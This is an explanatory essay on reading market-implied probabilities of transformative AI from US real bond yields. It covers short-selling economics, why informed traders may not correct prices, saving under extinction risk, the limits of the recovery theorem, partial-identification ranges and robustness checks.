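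The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a closer comparison, but commenters on the post disagreed about whether the market reacted too slowly. US shares began to fall sharply on 20 February 2020, about two weeks after some commenters had started stocking up on supplies. Another commenter replied that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. If people can't agree about this in hindsight, a price that concerns the 2040s is much harder to judge.

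Bond investors are at least paying attention to AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields move around the time of AI releases. PIMCO, a bond manager, concluded that AI could lower real rates over the medium term, partly because anxious people would save more, so an investor can take AI seriously and still buy bonds.

### Betting on higher real rates

Someone who thinks real yields are too low can sell long inflation-linked bonds short, which means borrowing a bond, selling it and buying it back later. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond rises by 2 percentage points, the bond loses

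$$1 - e^{-0.02 \times 30} = 1 - e^{-0.6} \approx 45\%$$

of its value, and the short seller gains that amount.

Waiting is expensive for a short seller, because a zero-coupon bond gains value every year as it approaches maturity and the seller has to buy it back at the higher price. Suppose the real yield is 3%, the seller earns a real 1.5% a year on the sale proceeds, and borrowing the bond costs 0.5% a year. The table shows the result for each 100 of bonds sold.

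| What the yield does | Cost of buying the bond back | Proceeds, with interest and fees | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 2 points at once | 54.9 | 100.0 | +45.1 |
| Stays at 3% for ten years | 135.0 | 110.5 | −24.5 |
| Stays at 3% for ten years, then rises 2 points | 90.5 | 110.5 | +20.0 |
| Falls 1 point at once | 135.0 | 100.0 | −35.0 |

If yields take ten years to rise, waiting costs the seller more than half of the profit. Each year costs about 2, so the trade breaks even only if the seller sees at least a 4% chance each year of a two-point jump in yields. That jump depends on other investors changing their minds, which may be much less likely than AI arriving.

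Chow and colleagues estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in US Treasuries alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of them, and a three-point rise in rates would have cut their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds maturing in more than ten years accounted for slightly more than half of that sensitivity. Chow and colleagues also estimated that a fund of long inflation-linked bonds would lose 60%, which they calculated by multiplying the rise in yields by the fund's sensitivity to a small change. This overstates the loss because a bond's price falls more slowly as its yield climbs, so a 20-year zero-coupon bond would lose 45%.

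The trade has made money since the post appeared, though this does not prove that the market has begun to price in AI. The US 30-year real yield had risen by about 1.5 percentage points by August 2026, so a 30-year zero-coupon bond sold short at the start would have lost roughly 30% of its value. Ten-year real yields have risen further since August, from 2.40% to 2.95% in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was mostly in real rates, so someone who sold ordinary Treasuries would also have gained this year.

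#### Borrowing instead

A person can also borrow long-term and spend the money now, which makes sense even if the market price is never corrected. Chow and colleagues propose that philanthropists do this to fund AI safety research. Ignoring impatience, borrowing for 30 years at a real rate of 3% is worthwhile for someone who sees at least a 59% chance that money will be useless by then. Few charities can borrow as cheaply as the US government, though, and at 5% the break-even chance rises to 77%.

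### Why informed traders might leave the price alone

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the post, argues that a bet on transformative AI can't make anyone better off. Its example is a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. On the last day before arrival, the machine is worthless to its owner, who will soon be either dead or too rich to care about the money. So nobody should pay for it the day before that, or on any earlier day, however certain they are that transformative AI is coming.

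A short position in bonds is different because it pays as soon as yields rise, which could happen years before AI arrives. The essay accepts this but estimates that yields would rise only if tens of millions of people saved less. Traders who expect AI soon have reason to spend more themselves, but even very rich people can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings.

That estimate looks reasonable, and perhaps low. If the world saves about $30 trillion a year, 30 million people who each spent an extra $10,000 would reduce saving by 1%. Real interest rates would then rise by only about an eighth of a point, if each extra point frees up funds worth 2% of world output, as in the earlier data-centre example.

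Chow and colleagues have replied that the same argument would apply to any mispriced asset, since every trader who spots a wrong price depends on others eventually agreeing. But most mispriced assets eventually pay out. When a company reports its profits, for instance, a trader who predicted them correctly gets paid even if nobody else was convinced beforehand. If a trader bets on transformative AI, its arrival may prove the bet right but also make the winnings useless.

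They accept that a very sudden arrival of AI could prevent any correction. But they argue that anyone who refuses the trade for this reason must expect an overnight takeover by AI and also think that markets absorb information very slowly. That seems too strict, because a trader who expected a year's warning might still decline. A year may be too short to enjoy the winnings, and the collateral would be locked up until the trade paid off.

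#### Surviving until the correction

A short seller has to put up collateral, and the broker demands more if bond prices rise. According to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026), the nominal 30-year yield peaked at 5.66% on 5 October, fell for five weeks to 5.26% by 6 November, and then rose by 0.22 points in a single week. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond had fallen by the same 0.40 points, its price would have risen by about 13%. A trader who sold short when the yield peaked, with collateral of 10 for every 100 of bonds and no more to add, would have lost all of it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), the ten-year real yield jumped from 2.63% to 2.92% in the ten days after 6 November, but by then the trader would already have been forced out.

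Professional traders also have to show results long before 2050. One commenter on the post said that the trading firm Jane Street does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute episode, Halperin agrees that markets correct errors less reliably when the correction takes a long time. Four years before a US presidential election, betting markets often price hopeless candidates as if they had a real chance, because betting against them would tie up money until the election.

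#### Capital that goes elsewhere

The best-known investor acting on short timelines is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin inspired the original post. He expects rates to rise as bond traders start to take AI into account. Halperin put the size of Aschenbrenner's fund at about $1.5 billion, which is less than a hundredth of 1% of the $17 trillion of Treasuries in Chow and colleagues' calculation. Even if the fund shorted Treasuries worth twenty times its size, the position would equal less than 0.2% of that total.

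Investors with short timelines also have better uses for their money than trading bonds. A commenter on *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* says they know many who bet through AI shares because the returns are higher, and who like cheap 30-year mortgages for similar reasons. These investors expect property rights to survive in at least some scenarios with advanced AI. Their money could push up share prices while leaving bond yields almost unchanged, so uncorrected yields wouldn't mean that informed investors had no view.

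Some of the largest bondholders buy for reasons unrelated to forecasts. A pension fund can buy bonds that mature in 2056 to make sure it can pay the pensions it owes that year, and its regulator won't let it set aside less money because its managers expect AI to make pensions unnecessary. Central banks buy bonds to steer the economy or to hold reserves. The more of the market these buyers hold, the more bonds other investors have to sell before the yield reflects their own beliefs.

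### Do people save less when they expect disaster?

The extinction half of the argument assumes that people save less when they think extinction is more likely. Chow and colleagues cite a few studies which found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. During the Cuban missile crisis, shares in companies based in likely target cities also did worse than other shares. Chow and colleagues consider this evidence very limited, partly because it concerns disasters that some people would survive. People who feared war may also have differed in other ways that affected their saving, such as income.

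They put more weight on studies of individual life expectancy, such as those on AIDS treatment in Malawi and on Huntington's disease. In another experiment in Malawi, researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy how long they could expect to live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. This result is better evidence than the fall in college attendance among people with the Huntington's gene. Someone who gives up on college could still be saving for their children, who can't inherit a degree. Children can inherit livestock, so the Malawi result is harder to explain in that way.

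Critics object that people plan for the worlds in which they survive. If extinction makes every choice irrelevant, they argue, a sensible person ignores it and saves as usual. But money spent today is enjoyed whether or not the world ends. Take someone with 100 to spend over two periods, no interest and $\gamma = 1$. If survival is certain, the best plan is to spend 50 in each period. With a survival probability of $s$, it is to spend

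$$c_1 = \frac{100}{1+s}$$

in the first period and keep the rest. A 50% chance of extinction raises first-period spending to 67, and a 10% chance raises it to 53. The person still plans for survival, but saves less.

The critics have a point about small risks. With a 50% chance of extinction, adjusting the plan is worth as much to this person as being 6% richer. With a 10% chance, it is worth only as much as being 0.14% richer, and most people wouldn't bother to adjust. If traders can't correct the price for them, a moderate fear of extinction could be widespread yet hardly affect yields.

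Fear of losing a job, by contrast, makes people save more, as in Maresca's 2026 model and the Minneapolis Fed's *How Is AI Influencing Interest Rates, Investment, Productivity, Prices, and More?* Halperin has heard both responses in San Francisco. The economist Anton Korinek has put less into his children's college fund, while others save heavily because they don't know what is coming. When asked about retirement saving in Justified Posteriors' *Basil Halperin*, Halperin said he puts in only enough to get his employer's matching contribution.

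### Silicon Valley, researchers and the market

In the Mercatus Center interview of March 2026, Halperin said that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that another industrial revolution was close, but that prices in financial markets did not seem to reflect much confidence in one. Halperin doesn't think one side has to go bankrupt, because AI companies could keep growing very fast, as in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, without the economy growing by 30% a year. Most of that investment could then pay off even if the bond market was right.

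Another reason is that Silicon Valley owns only a small part of the world's wealth. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Halperin described asset prices as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps by willingness to take risks. If investors with 2% of the wealth expected growth to rise by 28 percentage points and everyone else expected no change, the average forecast would rise by 0.56 points. Under the smoothing rule with $\gamma = 1$, real rates would rise by the same amount, which would be hard to detect given the uncertainty about the baseline. If prices are such an average, the case for market efficiency is also weaker, because it depends on informed traders having more influence than their wealth alone would give them.

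Surveys of AI researchers count each person equally. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, whose median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2059. Assuming a constant hazard from 2026, that median implies a 47% chance of arrival within 30 years. With $\gamma = 1$ and 30% growth after arrival, the 30-year real yield would be about 1.8 percentage points above the baseline.

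The August 2026 yield of 2.96% would match that forecast if the baseline were about 1.1%, close to the average yield of the 2010s. If the baseline were instead 2.06%, the average ten-year yield before the financial crisis, the August 2026 yield would be about 0.9 percentage points too low. So we can't tell from bond yields whether investors disagree with the researchers. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and machines that outperform people at every task would not necessarily cause 30% growth or extinction.

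Halperin's own forecast is much harder to reconcile with the market. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Halperin gave a 10% to 15% chance of radical change before 2030 and a 50% to 80% chance of transformative AI between 2035 and 2050. Even the low ends of those ranges add up to 60% by 2050, which would put the 30-year real yield about 3 percentage points above the baseline. The August yield would fit that forecast only if the baseline were roughly zero.

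## Combining the prices and reporting a range

Anyone who turns a yield into a probability makes the same series of choices, whether or not they write them down. The analyst has to

1. define the event and the date by which it has to happen,
2. pick a security and record its price on a given day,
3. choose a range for the baseline, including the term premium and everything else in the yield that is unrelated to AI,
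4. decide what a payment would be worth to its holder after the event,
5. calculate every probability that fits the price under those choices, and
6. run the same calculation in places where the answer should be zero.

Someone judging a published estimate can go through the same list and look for choices the author made without mentioning them.

### More unknowns than prices

A 30-year bond gives only one equation, but even a small model has six unknowns: the yearly hazard $h$, the jump in growth $\Delta$, risk aversion $\gamma$, the baseline $b$, the premiums mixed into the yield, and the share of output that goes to the owners of listed companies.

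Bonds of other maturities are of limited help, because each adds a yield but also two unknowns, the hazard and the baseline rate for the extra years. Bond prices also can't separate $\gamma$ from $\Delta$ in the growth case, because the formula contains them only as the product $\gamma\Delta$. With the same baseline, investors with $\gamma = 1$ who expect growth to jump by 28 points will pay the same for every bond as investors with $\gamma = 2$ who expect a jump of 14 points.

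Shares could separate the two in principle. Under the smoothing rule, the interest rate after arrival rises by $\gamma\Delta$, while the gap between a share's discount rate and its dividend growth changes by $(\gamma-1)\Delta$. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves $\Delta$. But this works only if dividends grow as fast as the economy. People who buy AI shares are usually betting that AI profits will grow faster, so using the share price adds dividend growth as another unknown along with the extra equation.

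| Price | What it determines | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| One real yield | Baseline, premiums and AI effect added together | Hazard from baseline |
| Real yields at several maturities | The same sum for each period | A rising hazard from a rising term premium; $\gamma$ from $\Delta$ |
| Nominal and real bonds with the same maturity | Risk-adjusted inflation in worlds where money still has value | Expected inflation from premiums |
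| Share price | Discounted profits from all future years | Growth, profit share and discount rate |
| Dividend future | Risk-adjusted dividends in one year | Growth from profit share |
| Default swap | One company's default hazard times the loss | Weak demand for AI from a rival's success |
| Event contract | Risk-neutral chance of the event it names | Belief from the value of money after the event |

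No price in the table separates extinction from unlimited abundance.

An analyst can always get a single answer from the prices by adding assumptions, and the result may look very convincing. The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists US real yields on 2 December 2026 of 2.91% at ten years, 3.14% at twenty and 3.28% at thirty. Suppose the baseline is the same at every maturity, the hazard is constant, and arrival brings 30% growth with $\gamma = 1$. Then only a baseline of 1.8% and a hazard of 1.7% a year fit the ten-year and 30-year yields, which implies a 40% chance of arrival by 2056. These values predict a 20-year yield of 3.17%, close to the actual 3.14%.

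But the answer depends entirely on assuming a flat baseline. If the term premium was 0.37 percentage points higher at thirty years than at ten, the same yields are consistent with a zero chance of AI. If AI's arrival meant extinction, a constant hazard would raise all three yields equally, so the slope couldn't be used to estimate that hazard.

### Could more prices remove the risk adjustment?

Stephen Ross's 2015 recovery theorem seems to remove the need to know $\gamma$. It assumes that the discount factor is a constant for time multiplied by a ratio of two numbers, one for the current state and one for the future state. Under that assumption, an analyst with enough prices can calculate beliefs.

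Take an economy that is either normal or in a slump, and suppose these are the prices of claims that pay 1 next year.

| State today | Claim on normal times | Claim on a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.864 | 0.120 |
| Slump | 0.384 | 0.480 |

In normal times the risk-neutral probability of a slump is 0.120/0.984, or 12.2%. To find the belief behind it, we need an asset whose price is always the same fraction of what it pays in the current state. An asset that pays 1 in normal times and 0.8 in a slump works. In normal times it costs 0.864 + 0.8 × 0.120 = 0.96, and in a slump it costs 0.384 + 0.8 × 0.480 = 0.768, which is 96% of 0.8. If the economy can get from any state to any other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem from matrix algebra guarantees that only one pattern of positive payoffs works, apart from its scale.

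The recovered probability of a move is the fraction of this asset's price that comes from that move. For a slump, that is 0.096/0.96, or 10%. If Ross's assumption holds, investors believe the chance of a slump is 10%, and the other 2.2 points reflect their dislike of slumps.

Borovička and colleagues show that a discount factor generally has three parts: the constant for time, the ratio of the two states' numbers, and a multiplier that averages exactly one. The multiplier carries the effects of permanent shocks, and Ross's assumption sets it to one in every state. Prices determine the first two parts uniquely but contain no information about the multiplier. If the multiplier isn't one in every state, the method includes it in the probabilities.

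Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that consumption doubles permanently, and that otherwise it stays the same. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.98$, the discount factor is 0.49 after a doubling and 0.98 otherwise. A claim on the doubling costs 0.0245 and a safe bond costs 0.9555 every year, however rich people have become. The safe bond is therefore the asset with a constant price ratio, and the recovered probability of a doubling is the risk-neutral probability, 0.0245/0.9555, or 2.6%. The method has multiplied the true 5% by the multiplier after a doubling, which is 0.49/0.9555, or 0.51.

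Transformative AI is an even harder case because it would arrive only once. Suppose consumption is flat before arrival and grows by 30% a year afterwards, and the hazard of arrival is 2% a year. The only asset with a constant price ratio and no negative payoffs pays 1 before arrival and nothing afterwards. Its entire price comes from worlds without AI, so the method recovers a zero chance of arrival. The result would be the same if the hazard were 10%, or if arrival meant extinction, because the method treats the hazard as impatience.

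More general versions of the theorem have the same problem. *The Martin Integral Representation of Markovian Pricing Kernels* (2015) proves that recovery is possible if the economy keeps returning to earlier states. Otherwise the analyst has to supply information that prices don't contain. *Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators* (2014) notes that Ross's own extension to a continuous range of states needs a discount factor that stays above some positive minimum, but extinction or unlimited abundance would take it to zero.

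To keep using the method, an analyst might treat an AI boom as very long rather than permanent, so that the economy eventually returns to its earlier state. Borovička and colleagues conclude that approximations of this sort make the identification of beliefs tenuous. They add that data on how the economy has moved between states could supply the missing information. Such data exist for recessions, but nobody has data on how often transformative AI arrives.

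### From weak assumptions to strong ones

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers facing problems like this should instead begin with assumptions that almost everyone accepts and report every value that fits the data. They should then add stronger assumptions one at a time and show how much each narrows the answer, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they believe. Economists call this approach partial identification, and they call the values left at each stage the identified set.

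The table does this for the 30-year real yield of 3.28%, using the lower bound and the recovery formula from the bond model. As before, it treats the official yield as a zero-coupon yield.

| Assumption added | Chance of transformative AI by 2056 |
|---|---|
| The pricing equation holds | 0% to 100% |
| Until AI arrives, people value consumption as they would without the prospect of AI, and the baseline is at most 3% | 8% to 100% |
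| The baseline is at least 1%, and after arrival a payment keeps at most 20% of its baseline value on average | 8% to 62% |
| The baseline is between 1.5% and 2.5% | 21% to 52% |
| The baseline is 2%, the hazard is constant, and arrival brings 30% growth with $\gamma = 1$ | 35% |

Only the second assumption produces a lower limit that doesn't depend on what AI does to the economy. That limit is fragile, because the set starts at zero again if the baseline could be 3.3%. There is no upper limit until the third row, which rules out mild outcomes. Most of the disagreement about AI and interest rates concerns the fourth row, and reporting only the last row hides that disagreement.

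An identified set, such as "21% to 52%", differs from a margin of error because collecting more of the same data does not narrow it. A million more bond trades would only confirm that the yield was 3.28%. To narrow the range, an economist needs better evidence about the baseline.

### Estimates from the current yield

The next table shows single estimates under different combinations of assumptions. The 1% baseline is roughly the average yield of the 2010s, and the 2% baseline is roughly the average yield of the years before the financial crisis. The 3.5% baseline adds an assumed term premium of 0.7 percentage points to the 2.8% rate without AI in Chow and colleagues' model. The hazard is constant, growth without AI is 2% a year, and $\gamma = 1$ unless the table gives another value.

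The rows with 5% growth do not meet the strict definition of transformative AI, but many economists would find 5% the most natural assumption. Chow and colleagues cite a survey that asked European economists how AI would affect world growth over the next decade. In it, 64% chose an increase to between 4% and 6%, and the rest expected no change. Many of the 64% commented that they expected a smaller increase.

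| What arrival brings | Baseline 1% | Baseline 2% | Baseline 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | 32% | None fits |
| 30% growth | 54% | 35% | None fits |
| 5% growth | 99% | 78% | None fits |
| 5% growth, $\gamma = 0.5$ | None fits | Over 99% | None fits |
| Reversed sign: the riskless rate falls to zero | None fits | None fits | 9% |

Each figure is the probability that the event in that row happens by 2056. "None fits" means that no probability between 0% and 100% reproduces the yield. With a 3.5% baseline, this happens in the first four rows because the actual yield is below the baseline and AI can only raise it. With a 1% baseline and $\gamma = 0.5$, it happens because the yield is 2.28 points above the baseline, and even an immediate and certain switch to 5% growth would add only 1.5 points.

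An empty cell is useful because it rules out a combination of assumptions. It does not mean that investors give AI no chance, and code that replaces a negative probability with zero will confuse the two.

The last row is a crude version of the models in which AI lowers interest rates. It assumes that the riskless rate drops from the baseline to zero when AI arrives and stays there, which makes a bond payment worth more. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, described by Marginal Revolution, AI lowers yields only slightly, so that model would probably imply a probability above 9%. If there is competition for wealth, as in Maresca's 2025 model, the figures in the second row are too high.

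Averaging the cells would be a mistake, because they are answers to different questions and an average would give each combination of assumptions an equal weight that nobody has argued for. The rows are also alternative explanations of the same evidence. With a 2% baseline, there are 1.28 points of yield to explain. If $\gamma = 1$ and investors are certain that AI will add 1.28 points to growth from now on, the added growth explains all 1.28 points, and none are left to attribute to extinction or 30% growth.

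### Checks that expose a bad estimate

#### Earlier dates

Almost no investors can have been pricing in transformative AI in the early 2010s, so a sound method should infer a very low probability from prices at that time. FRED's monthly averages put the 30-year real yield at 2.16% in February 2010. With a fixed baseline of 1%, that yield implies a probability of at least 29% that transformative AI arrives by 2040. By December 2019 the yield had fallen to 0.52%, which is below the baseline, so no probability is consistent with it.

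Using a recent yield as the baseline fails too. The 30-year real yield rose 1.28 points, from 0.33% in December 2012 to 1.61% in December 2013, after the Federal Reserve signalled that it would buy fewer bonds. A 2% baseline leaves the same amount to be attributed to AI today. An analyst who used the December 2012 yield as the baseline would have concluded a year later that investors saw at least a 32% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

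Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the bond's real yield rose from 2.473% at its first sale in February to 2.973% at the August auction. With a 2% baseline, that rise nearly doubles the lower bound on the probability of AI's arrival, from 13% to 25%. Tipswatch attributes the rise mostly to the war in Iran and heavier borrowing, but a calculation with a fixed baseline counts all of it as evidence about AI.

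#### Other countries

Extinction would affect lenders everywhere, so estimates from different countries should agree. In spring 2026, Britain sold inflation-linked bonds maturing in 2049 at a real yield of 2.16%, while the American 30-year real yield averaged 2.66% in April. With a 2% baseline for both, the British yield implies a 4% chance of extinction by 2049 and the American yield implies 14%.

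The gap was much wider in autumn 2021, when the American 30-year yield was between −0.3% and −0.45%, compared with −2.4% on the British 50-year bond cited by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. A shared fear of extinction can't explain a difference of about two points between two rich countries, so most of it must come from different baselines. Each country therefore needs its own baseline, and readers should be suspicious of an estimate that works only with American data.

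#### Placebo dates

Studies of AI news can use days with other events as a comparison. Andrews and Farboodi reran their test with placebo dates drawn from Federal Reserve meetings, large technology companies' conferences, auctions of long Treasuries, and official reports on inflation, employment and retail sales. Long-term yields still fell unusually far around the AI releases that shortened the Metaculus forecast. This makes it less likely that the fall came from one of these regular events coinciding with a release, though unscheduled news could still explain it.

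Someone estimating the level of the probability can test the method by recalculating the probability before and after each Treasury auction. If it moves as much around auctions as it does around important AI news, the method is mostly measuring influences on bond prices other than AI.

#### Half a point on the baseline

With 30% growth and a 2% baseline, the estimate is 35%. Lowering the baseline to 1.5% raises the estimate to 46%, and raising the baseline to 2.5% lowers it to 23%. With 5% growth, the same changes move the estimate from 78% to 92% and 55%, respectively. Half a point is a small change, since credible estimates of the neutral rate have differed by more than a percentage point. If a change that small overturns a conclusion, such as "investors think transformative AI is more likely than not", the conclusion depends mainly on the choice of baseline.

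#### Share prices

An estimate from bonds also implies a dividend yield for shares. The extinction row with a 2% baseline needs a hazard of 1.28% a year. With $\gamma = 1$ and dividends that grow as fast as the economy, the dividend yield should equal impatience plus the risk premium plus the hazard. Wachter and Wachter put the dividend yield of the S&P 500 at 1.06% in May 2026, which is less than the hazard alone.

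Counting buybacks could make the estimate easier to reconcile with share prices. If companies return another 1.5% of their value each year through buybacks, impatience and the risk premium together can account for only 1.28 percentage points, whereas Wachter and Wachter assume a risk premium of 5%. The estimate then fits share prices only if investors expect profits to grow faster than the economy for a long time, or barely mind the risk of owning shares. Either could be true, but the analyst has to state which one the estimate assumes.

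### What to publish with the number

The report should give readers enough detail to repeat the calculation and replace any assumption in it. It should define the event and state the deadline, the exact security, the date of its price, and the range of baselines with the reason for each end. It should also state the assumed value of money after arrival, the direction in which AI can move interest rates in the model, and the results of the checks, including the failures. If the analyst tried several baselines or event lists before choosing one, the report should include the others.

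For the yield of 2 December 2026, an honest summary could be quite short:

The US 30-year real yield was 3.28%. This implies that investors saw a 21% to 52% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2056, under three assumptions: the prospect of AI raises yields as the smoothing rule predicts, the baseline yield without that prospect is between 1.5% and 2.5%, and a bond payment would lose at least 80% of its value on average after transformative AI arrived. If the baseline is 3.3% or more, the yield is compatible with no chance at all. With a fixed 1% baseline, the same method gives a chance of at least 29% in February 2010, when there was little reason to think investors saw one.
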